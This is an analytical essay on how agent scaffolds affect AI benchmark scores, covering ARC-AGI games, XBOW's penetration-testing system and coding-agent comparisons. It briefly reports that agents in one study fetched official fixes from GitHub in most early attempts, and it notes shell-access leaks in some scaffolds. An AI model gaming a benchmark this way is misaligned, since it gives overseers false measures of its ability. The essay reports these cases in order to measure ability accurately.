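A log is of little use if the model can only read it, because it can run to more than 300,000 lines, most of them irrelevant at any moment. With Python, the model can write a short program that finds every move that was followed by a change in score, or that checks a proposed rule against all the boards so far. The log also made other kinds of memory nearly unnecessary. When the researchers wiped the agent's own notes and programs after every call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%, while the agent without a log lost about four points. The agent with the log also did no worse when they forced Codex to compact its context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, presumably because it could look up whatever the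 summary had left out.

The gain varied widely between games. In one maze with two linked blocks, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and 34.2% on average without it. In games where the current board contains nearly everything a player needs, both agents did well and the log added little.

With a worse memory, an agent can lose track of which of its beliefs are guesses. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026), from a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose and repeatedly summarised it, reducing 2,416 entries to 106. The agent had guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited. It filed the guess under confirmed mechanics and treated it as fact from then on. The team's later agents used the log from PRO-LONG and wrote their theories as programs, which they could run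 against the recorded history. When the level changed, these agents abandoned 74% of their existing scripts, but this did little harm because they could rebuild what they needed from the log.

Several teams have gone further and asked the model to write a working copy of the game. In Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati's *Tycho* (2026), the agent can write a Python program that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board. The scaffold replays past moves through the program and reports any mismatch. Once the predictions match the record, the agent can search the program for a winning sequence before making a real move. This helps a great deal because the score counts only real moves.

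More checking was not always better, however. Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent scored highest, 88.49%, when it decided whether to ask a helper to build or repair the program. When the scaffold triggered repairs automatically after every mismatch, the programs became much more accurate, but the score was 83.07%. A program that accurately predicts how pieces move may still be wrong about the goal, and repairing it takes effort that the agent could have spent elsewhere. Each policy was run only once, so the five-point difference could also be due to chance.

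GPT-5.6 Sol has results on the same 25 public games in four scaffolds, including one that *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes:

| Scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol | Main additions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes in the model's own replies | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | Stored memories and a program that models the game | 85.1% |
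| *Tycho* | Full record, optional model of the game, replay checks, a helper | 100.0% |

These steps aren't a controlled experiment, because the teams also differed in prompts and limits. The lower two scaffolds contain advice on approaching games of this kind, and their builders could practise on the public games. Still, the model and the games are the same, and differences in set-up alone seem unlikely to explain an 87-point range.

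### Supervision, and a misleading 30%

AVO, an agent system from NVIDIA, combines persistent memory with a supervisor. The memory stores earlier attempts, test results and reasoning so that the agent can resume where it stopped. The supervisor monitors the whole run and suggests another approach when the agent seems stuck or repetitive. With Claude Opus 5, AVO cleared all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%.

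It is unclear how much of this came from the supervisor, since NVIDIA did not run AVO without it. Scaffolds with quite different designs have done nearly as well with the same model. VISTA, which runs Opus 5 through Claude Code, also cleared every level but took 7,542 actions, and *Tycho* scored 100% in 6,641 actions. Opus 5 therefore doesn't need a supervisor to clear these games. A supervisor probably matters more on very long jobs, such as the seven-day run in which AVO tried over 500 ways of speeding up a program for graphics chips.

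The 30% baseline for Opus 5 can't be soundly compared with the near-perfect scores of AVO and Strands, because the scores come from different sets of games. NVIDIA's announcement describes AVO as taking Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but warns further down that the two numbers do not measure AVO's contribution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same comparison for Strands, an open-source scaffold, and treats the difference as intelligence that goes unused without a scaffold. The lower figure is the verified score of 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* states that verified scores come from the semi-private games, whereas AVO and Strands played the public ones. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 only at high effort, because time was short.

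Correcting for the different games is difficult because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is easier. It wrote in its technical report that the private games are significantly harder than the public ones, but its testing policy now states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the standard scaffold, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private, fit the earlier statement. Under the policy, ARC Prize treats a difference of up to 15 points between the sets as normal. If that holds for Opus 5, its public score in the standard scaffold would be between 15% and 45%, and the gain from AVO or Strands would be at least 55 points. The scaffold effect is therefore very large, although nobody has measured it properly.

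A smaller problem is that the announced 99.95% for Strands is the highest score from three runs. Wu and colleagues report that Opus 5 scored 96.87%, 98.33% and 99.95% in this scaffold. The runs differed in prompt and mode, so they are not exact repeats, but anyone trying it again should expect a slightly lower score.

Public games bring two further risks. To show that a high public score can be meaningless, ARC Prize released a "scaffold" that gets 100% by replaying human solutions. An agent with a shell may also find information it shouldn't have. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) describes such leaks in earlier scaffolds and how he closed them. Both risks are lower for results on the semi-private games, like those for Astra.

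### Did the gain come with the new models?

Much weaker models had gained enormously from scaffolds months before Opus 5 and Astra produced the headline results. The dates therefore do not support the conclusion that existing scaffolds revealed hidden capabilities in the new models.

| Model | Standard scaffold, semi-private games | Rich scaffold, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 36.1% (Symbolica), 42.4% (*PRO-LONG*) |
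| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 46.8% (Wu and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 41.2% (*PRO-LONG*), 50.2% (*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 88.5% (*Tycho*) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 85.1% (*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*), 100% (*Tycho*) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% (*Tycho*, AVO) |

The columns use different games, so the gaps between them are only approximate. This hardly matters for the first four models, because a model that scores around 1% on one set of games is unlikely to score 40% on the other with the same scaffold.

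The earliest result came on the day the benchmark was released. In *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the company Symbolica reports that Opus 4.6 cleared 113 levels in its scaffold, in which a main agent delegates to helpers that send back short summaries. The run cost $1,005. The same model in the standard scaffold scored about 0.25%, and that run cost $8,900. Symbolica and Duke University's *PRO-LONG* team had both built scaffolds before the launch, working from three preview games.

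*Tycho* comes closest to a release-day case. Its builders finished their comparison with Opus 4.8 by 13 July 2026, and Opus 5 came out on 24 July. They then ran Opus 5 under the policy that had worked best with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored 88.49% under that policy, against 1.5% in the standard scaffold according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A tester who knew those two numbers would have expected Opus 5 to score near the maximum. The scaffold raised Opus 5's score by about 70 points, compared with 87 for Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 had less left to gain.

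AVO and Strands are harder to classify. NVIDIA had used AVO for its work on graphics chips before adapting it to the games with parts of VISTA's game interface. The general agent was therefore ready-made, but its connection to the games was new. Strands is a general library that developers already use in their products. It takes its way of playing, with a log file and short plans, from *PRO-LONG*. The Strands announcement mentions Astra, so it dates from September or later, at least five weeks after Opus 5. Any improvement from fitting the scaffold to Opus 5 by then would be later gain. But the design was older than the model, and a user could probably have obtained most of the result on the day Opus 5 was released by changing the model's name.

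Whether scaffolds help newer models more than older ones depends on the scaffold and on the scale used to measure the gain. Fox and colleagues found that the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for each of three models, so the gain in points varied little even though Claude Fable 5 was far stronger than the other two. The scaffold in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* helped the newer model more in points, adding about 50 for GPT-5.5 and 72 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the starting scores were near zero, the order reverses in log-odds, with a lift of 5.5 for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for Sol. GPT-5.5's starting score is from the semi-private games, but the reversal holds as long as its starting score on the public games was below about 2.6%.

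These averages hide how much a scaffold's effect varies between games. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without help and 97.1% in the Duke scaffold. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the Duke scaffold, and 0.22% in Symbolica's. Opus 5 clears every level of BP35 in *Tycho* or AVO. So on some games scaffolds added almost nothing until a newer model could use them or no longer needed them. Published scores do not show which was true of BP35. Results from weak models confirm that a scaffold's benefit depends on the model's ability. Wu and colleagues put Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, into the same kind of loop as Opus 5, and it scored between 6.8% and 8.4%.

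By late 2026, even the elaborate parts of these scaffolds no longer mattered to the score. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models, every policy averaged at least 98.68%, including the one with no program that models the game. The number of actions and the cost still varied. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100% for about $31, whereas less than four months earlier Opus 5 had needed $2,986.

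### Standard settings or production settings

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scaffold gives the right score. ARC Prize treats ARC-AGI-3 as a test of general intelligence, and people who take it at the foundation's testing centre get no tools, advice or practice. It argues that a model that needs a specially designed scaffold is relying partly on the designers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this with the Duke results, which were excellent on some games and zero on others, and concludes that such scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. But neither of the two games it cites is among the three that the designers worked with, so the success was also on an unseen game, which weakens the example.

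In its coverage of OpenAI's experiment, The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It added that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features. If so, the common scaffold was not equally minimal for every model, since the same rules can lower one company's score more than another's.

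OpenAI argues that no test measures a model alone. It trains its models to keep their reasoning over a long conversation, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold that discards the reasoning puts them in a situation that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI therefore recommends tests that use the settings of real products. The company benefits from this advice, but anyone can check it because the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

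The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The standard scaffold is for comparing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, and news reports, including TNW's, mistakenly compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's came from the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

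Testing a model with production settings shows what users can do with it on release day. If ARC Prize had run Astra only in its standard scaffold, it would have reported 62.7%, even though any developer could reach 98% or more with existing features. ARC Prize ran Astra in both scaffolds and published both scores at launch, so there was no release-day gap for these two scaffolds. It now intends to report the two labeled scores side by side.

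The foundation also expects the distinction to fade. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If good ideas about memory and planning are also built into models, scores in the standard scaffold will rise without anyone changing the scaffold. This may already partly explain the rise from 1.5% with Opus 4.8 to 30% with Opus 5 less than two months later.

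## When an existing scaffold received a new model

Most of the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from scaffolds that their builders had tailored to those games. More direct evidence about what a new model can do on release day comes from companies that put a newer model into a scaffold they already used and measured the difference. Two companies reported such results in 2025: XBOW, which sells automated security testing, and Poetiq, a start-up that builds reasoning systems on top of other companies' models. XBOW tested three more models in its system in the spring of 2026, and one of them at first seemed worse than an earlier model.

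### GPT-5 before release

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, released with the model on 7 August 2025, covers two kinds of security exercise. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to exploit a weakness in a deliberately flawed program or website to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges and gave the model a Linux machine with common security tools and a scaffold for running commands. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, though o3 kept the top score on the professional-level challenges. In the cyber range exercise, the model has to carry out a whole operation in an emulated network. GPT-5 had 30 attempts at each of five scenarios and, like o3, solved none of them without hints.

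OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not meet its threshold for high cyber risk. It added that the scores were probably lower bounds, because "additional scaffolding or improved capability elicitation could substantially increase observed performance".

A smaller version of the model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better in the cyber range than the full one. It solved one scenario in two of its 30 attempts, and with hints it became the first model to solve a harder scenario. OpenAI thought this was probably because the two models construct their solutions differently, with the full model's runs typically being shorter. If so, some of the full model's failures came from how it worked in that set-up rather than from a lack of skill, although two successes are very weak evidence.

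The security company Pattern Labs, now Irregular, also tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before release and found progress. It allowed 50 turns per challenge and used elicitation techniques meant to bring out the model's best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed and did better on those that both could solve. The company still judged that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its own summary, Irregular wrote that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but failed to pursue it, either because it judged it unlikely to work or because it tried simpler ideas instead.

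### GPT-5 in XBOW's system

XBOW's software performs penetration tests, which are attacks on a customer's systems that the customer has authorised. The system was in use before GPT-5 existed. A coordinator directs the work of agents that each specialise in one class of security flaw, the agents use tools designed for language models, and separate validators check every flaw before XBOW reports it. Until August 2025, XBOW got its best results from a combination of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On 15 August, eight days after OpenAI published the system card, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported what happened when the company used GPT-5 instead:

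| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other agent's findings that a single run also found | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to a working attack | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms for one class of flaw (unauthorised file reading) | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also ran the GPT-5 agent on live targets from HackerOne, a platform through which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. It had done the same run with the older models at a conference the week before. The GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. According to de Moor and Ziegler, only the model had changed between the two runs, although both were much shorter than a full penetration test.

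The overlap figures in the second row suggest a larger gain than the benchmark does. If both percentages compare the same two lists of flaws, the GPT-5 list was about three times as long (70/23). But a single run with GPT-5 missed 30% of the flaws the older models had found.

The "doubling" in the announcement's title fits the results on live targets better than those on the benchmark. XBOW (2026) later wrote that GPT-5 had more than doubled its agent's performance on both, but the agent's benchmark success rate rose from 55% to 79%, which is only a factor of 1.4. Its failure rate on the benchmark did fall by more than half, from 45% to 21%.

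### Was the capability hidden?

De Moor and Ziegler argue that their system unlocked dormant abilities that isolated tests had not revealed. Arranged as a two-by-two test, the evidence looks like this:

| | OpenAI's scaffold and tasks | XBOW's system and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | o3: about level with GPT-5 | Sonnet and Gemini: 55% |
| GPT-5 | About level with o3 | 79% |

XBOW ran old and new models on the same tasks in the rich scaffold, which covers half of the test. The other half, the comparison in a plain scaffold, comes from other tasks and uses a different older model.

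The difference in older models probably matters little. The Sonnet and Gemini combination was XBOW's best engine until then, and the company "didn't get much joy out of o3", so o3 would presumably have scored 55% or less in the same system. GPT-5's lead over o3 in that system would therefore be at least 24 points.

The difference in tasks matters more. OpenAI's challenges include cryptography and analyzing compiled programs, whereas XBOW mostly looks for flaws in websites. If GPT-5 had improved mainly at finding website flaws, it would have beaten o3 on XBOW's tasks in a plain scaffold too, and less of the gain would be due to XBOW's scaffold.

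The two companies also counted successes differently. OpenAI's main measure was whether a model solved a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. If o3 solved a challenge 30% of the time and GPT-5 solved it 60% of the time, o3 would have a 98.6% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts (1 − 0.7^12), and GPT-5 would be almost certain of one. The two models would look equal although GPT-5 was twice as reliable. XBOW's overlap figures come from single runs, which would reveal that difference, and de Moor and Ziegler report that GPT-5 found flaws more consistently. Part of the contrast could therefore come from the counting rule rather than the scaffolds. The counting rule can't explain the cyber range result, because neither model succeeded there even once.

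"Hidden" is also too strong a word, because Irregular had found GPT-5 better than o3 before release, and OpenAI published those results in the same system card. XBOW's announcement quotes only OpenAI's own tests. XBOW sells the system that gets the credit, and outsiders can't easily check the 79% because the benchmark is internal. Its live results may also be slightly too high, because XBOW's validator wrongly accepted some false findings that GPT-5 produced for one class of flaw.

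Even so, anyone relying on OpenAI's comparison with o3 would have expected XBOW to gain little from GPT-5, but it gained a lot. The interaction between model and scaffold may be large. To measure it, XBOW would have to run o3 and GPT-5 in a plain scaffold on its own benchmark and count single attempts.

The case also shows that a developer can vouch to outside testers only for the techniques it knows, since XBOW's scaffold belonged to another company. METR, which assessed GPT-5 for risks from autonomous action, had asked OpenAI about its background assumptions. In its summary of the replies, OpenAI stated that there were no known elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. XBOW's result doesn't contradict this, since METR was testing other abilities.

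XBOW had earlier seen the opposite pattern: models that did well elsewhere did badly in its system. The first reasoning models were very strong on mathematical proofs and logic puzzles, but de Moor and Ziegler call them "actively worse" as engines for XBOW's agents. Looking for a flaw in a website takes little planning and a lot of trial and error. An agent running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, once reasoned for many minutes before it sent the site a single request. It concluded that a particular flaw existed, then wrote an elaborate script that got every address on the site wrong. Turning on reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 very slightly, and xAI's Grok 4 was the first model to use it well.

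De Moor and Ziegler say it is too early to know exactly why GPT-5 did so much better, but they conclude that it must have much more general expertise in security than OpenAI's tests brought out. They also credit its better use of reasoning and its ability to write long, correct sequences of commands that explore a target and act on the result in one step. A scaffold that lets a model run whole scripts would bring out this ability, but would have done much less for earlier models that lacked it. This is a plausible reason for the scaffold's benefit to depend on the model, and a tester could check it by limiting every model to one short command per step.

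### Gemini 3 in Poetiq's loop

The measurement in Poetiq's case is more reliable because an independent body ran the test. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

Poetiq's scaffold is a refinement loop, a procedure that generates an answer, checks it against feedback and revises it, repeatedly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how it works:

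1. The model writes a program that is supposed to solve the puzzle.
2. The scaffold runs the program and checks whether its output is correct.
3. If there are errors, the model revises the program and the scaffold runs it again.
4. The scaffold combines the answers from several independent runs.

The loop suits these puzzles because the example pairs come with their solutions. A program that fails an example must be wrong, so the scaffold can reject it without using one of the two attempts.

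Poetiq says it adapted this loop using open models before Gemini 3 came out. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* reports that the company added Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release and announced preliminary results on 20 November 2025. By early December, ARC Prize had verified a version with Gemini 3 Pro on its semi-private puzzles, which it does not publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version scored 54% at about $31 a puzzle, compared with 31% at $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

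With 120 puzzles in the set, the 23-point gain amounts to about 28 more solved, too many to put down to chance. It also cost about 38 times as much per puzzle. Other results on the semi-private puzzles help to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the money:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Pang's refinement scaffold (September 2025) | 26.0% | about $4 |
| Berman's refinement scaffold (September 2025) | 29.4% | about $30 |
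| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $30.57 |

The first two rows come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with the listed cost divided by 120. The Opus figures come from ARC Prize's review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025).

Deep Think is Google's way of spending more computation on a problem. It scored 14 points more than Gemini 3 Pro at 95 times the cost, while Poetiq gained 23 points at less than half of Deep Think's price. Higher spending alone therefore doesn't explain Poetiq's result. A cautious estimate is that extra computation in any reasonable form would have produced about 14 of the 23 points, and Poetiq's design the other nine. Nine points is only about 11 puzzles, so the design's share is quite uncertain. A better control would be to spend $31 a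 puzzle on Gemini 3 Pro without the loop, for example by generating dozens of answers and submitting the two most common.

Comparison with Berman's scaffold suggests that the model contributed to Poetiq's higher score. Berman's scaffold cost about as much per puzzle and also used a refinement loop, though it evolved plain-language instructions instead of code. It scored 29.4% two months before Gemini 3 was released. Because the loops differ, the 25-point difference can't be attributed to the model alone, but a refinement loop at $30 a puzzle was clearly not enough by itself to reach Poetiq's score.

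By November 2025, a tester could have predicted this gain by looking up how much refinement scaffolds had raised scores before and adding that to the new model's plain score. The leaderboard has semi-private results from such scaffolds on the first ARC benchmark going back to June 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having a model generate and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle.

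It is harder to tell whether newer models gain more from the loop. ARC Prize says outsiders can make a model meaningfully more reliable by adding a refinement loop around it, and describes this as a new finding specific to models of late 2025, such as Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. That would mean the loop helps newer models more, but ARC Prize doesn't compare them with an older model in the same loop. Poetiq reported that Opus 4.5 did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro in its loop, at roughly $60 a puzzle. If Opus also reached 54%, it gained about 16 points, less than Gemini did, because it started higher. This is evidence that the loop works with more than one company's model, but the two models are almost the same age, so the result doesn't show whether newer models gain more.

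ARC Prize thinks the refinement scaffolds it has seen are specific to their domain and work only where the underlying model's knowledge already covers the subject. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct ARC names for the colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned them, which suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training. Poetiq agrees that the ARC solver is specialised, but says the larger system that produced it is meant for general use. The 23 points apply to tasks with a built-in check for wrong answers, and much ordinary work has no comparable check.

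General tools do not guarantee a large gain either. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent scaffold, to the ARC-AGI-3 games and let it use memory and run code. According to the ARC Prize leaderboard, it scored 5.2% on the public games, far below the scaffolds that teams had designed to keep and search a record of play.

### The GPT-5.2 result

In December 2025, Poetiq put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into its system and announced a score of 75% on ARC-AGI-2 for under $8 a puzzle. This was about 15 points above the previous best and well above the average human test-taker's 60%. Poetiq reported the score itself, and ARC Prize did not verify it because it is for the public puzzles. The community leaderboard lists no Poetiq result with GPT-5.2, though it also leaves out Poetiq's verified result with Gemini 3.

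The public score probably overstates the system's ability somewhat. The Decoder notes that many models do noticeably worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, which may be in their training data. Poetiq's earlier systems scored above 60% on the public set, while the version that ARC Prize verified scored 54%.

The switch to GPT-5.2 also required changes to the prompt and the code, according to The Decoder, although Poetiq says it made no adjustments specific to the model. The later gain includes any points that came from those changes. The price per puzzle was about a quarter of the $31 for the verified Gemini version, but it is unclear how much of the saving came from the model, because the prompt and the code had also changed.

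### A new model that looked worse

By spring 2026, XBOW was getting new models before the public did. This matters for the release-day gap, because a rich scaffold counts among the testers' scaffolds if a developer's partner tries it and reports on it before release.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026), published the same day, described what XBOW had learned from early access to the model. XBOW's benchmark by then consisted of open-source applications, each frozen at a version in which XBOW had once found a real flaw. XBOW gave each model a fixed number of calls and counted the flaws it found. Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer than its predecessors.

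The reason was a change in working style. Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took small, targeted steps and sooner reached the limit on calls, which had not held back earlier models. When Ziegler compared the models by tokens used instead, Opus 4.7 got further than Opus 4.6 on the same budget. It also did better for the same amount of time spent executing its actions.

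XBOW first tried to solve the problem by changing the prompt that asked the model which instruction to run next. XBOW added that the number of steps was limited and that an ambitious instruction was often preferable. Ziegler did not yet have a result from this change when he wrote. Even at the model's highest effort setting, its steps had remained much smaller than those of other models.

Anthropic's tests had also found no improvement in security work. *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end*, a blog post about the launch chart, cites Anthropic's figures showing that Opus 4.7 scored 0.7 points below Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a security benchmark, but gained 10.9 points on a hard version of SWE-bench. Anthropic's test and XBOW's unmodified system therefore roughly agreed on the model's ability to find flaws, and no gap between them was visible on release day without changing the budget.

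Opus 4.7 was immediately much better at another job in the same system. XBOW's agents often have to log in to websites, which means clicking small buttons at exact coordinates. On 200 test cases, Opus 4.6 clicked correctly 54.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 98.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 was also better at logging in, without any change to the prompts. Whether it looked much better or worse than Opus 4.6 when first swapped in therefore depended on which part of the scaffold used it.

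### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 needed no such rescue. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported on 23 April, after a couple of weeks of early access, that it missed 10% of the known flaws on XBOW's benchmark. Opus 4.6 had missed 18% and GPT-5 had missed 40%. Without access to an application's source code, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 had done with it. (GPT-5's 40% is much worse than the 21% failure rate of August 2025, so XBOW had presumably changed the benchmark in between, and the two sets of figures don't form one series.)

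XBOW announced GPT-5.5 as part of its product on 3 June, about six weeks later. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) reports 75% fewer misses than GPT-5 and 44% fewer than Opus 4.6, which are the April figures expressed as ratios. XBOW did not publish any later gain from fitting the model into the product over those six weeks.

Around March 2026, Anthropic invited XBOW to help assess Claude Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 12 May 2026) reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both had the source code. If Opus 4.6's rate was the 18% from the April post, Mythos Preview missed a little over 10%, almost the same as GPT-5.5. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and others, and also finds them tied. The comparison between these two models therefore came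 out the same in XBOW's scaffold as in simpler tests, unlike the comparison between GPT-5 and o3.

XBOW also removed parts of the set-up to see how much each contributed, which is closer to a factorial test than anything else it has published. Every flaw in its benchmark is visible in the source code, so a model that read code well enough could in principle find them all without using the running website. Even so, removing the live site lowered Mythos Preview's performance more than removing the code did, and it lowered other models' performance even more. This interaction goes against the claim that scaffolds help newer models more. Mythos Preview, the best of the models at reading code, gained the least from the tools for probing a live site because it could work out more by reading.

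Mythos Preview did worse than older models at checking whether a script might damage a customer's site, which a model can do before an XBOW agent runs the script. On borderline cases that XBOW had labelled by hand, Opus 4.6 was right 81.2% of the time and Mythos Preview 77.8%. The small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, though XBOW had tuned the prompts for it. Ziegler found that Mythos Preview tended to apply the safety rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. More precise rules might close the gap, but someone would have to write them after seeing the new model fail.

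A new model's higher cost can also cancel its gain in capability. Anthropic had indicated that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. When Ziegler compared models at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was not the best on XBOW's benchmarks, because a cheaper model with more time could reach the same accuracy for less. XBOW therefore keeps several models in its system and picks one for each job, so a new release may take over only some jobs.

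## Commercial coding scaffolds against simple ones

Companies have put more work into scaffolds for programming than for any other job, including ready-made ones such as Claude Code and Codex. If ready-made scaffolds regularly brought out capability that simple tests had missed, the effect should be easy to find in programming.

Public leaderboards can't settle how commercial scaffolds compare with simple ones. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) covers 168 runs submitted to SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold. For those models, the leaderboard can't show how much of the score came from the scaffold. Measuring that requires a controlled test that runs the same model on the same tasks and changes only the scaffold.

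### METR's time horizons

METR takes most of its time-horizon measurements in two scaffolds of its own, and people have objected that commercial scaffolds surely perform better. In February 2026, METR tested this objection with two models.

ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, is a single loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start helpers to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and their makers have tuned them to their own models.

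METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. To check the role of chance, METR used a bootstrap, recalculating the results on many sets of tasks drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

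These percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is ahead, not the size of its lead. METR concludes only that the commercial scaffolds don't make a huge difference, and it reports no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Only the Opus comparison tests a commercial scaffold against a simple one, since Triframe is fairly elaborate. METR also compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better in preliminary measurements.

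The software connecting the two products to METR's test system was rough. The scoring code rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them after reading the transcripts. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. More tokens would probably not have helped much. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also considered whether GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model trained for coding, would have done better in Codex. It doubted that the gain would exceed a factor of two, though a smaller gain could still be sizeable.

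### Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent

A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) made this comparison for seven models on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and the plain scaffold mini-SWE-agent. They cut off the agents' internet access after early runs in which agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

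Four of the models attempted the larger of two task sets, with 445 tasks that could be scored (391 for Opus 5.5):

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | Difference in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5% | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) |

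The average difference is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, where a scaffold might be expected to matter most, Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Across all seven models, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of these tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%.

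The table shows a weak sign of an interaction, since Claude Code's relative position improves as the models get stronger. But a test of whether the four differences vary by more than chance gave p = 0.06. A better fit with Opus could also explain the trend, because Claude Code works directly with Anthropic's models and needs a translation layer for the others. Even if the interaction is real, the change from the weakest model to the strongest is under four points.

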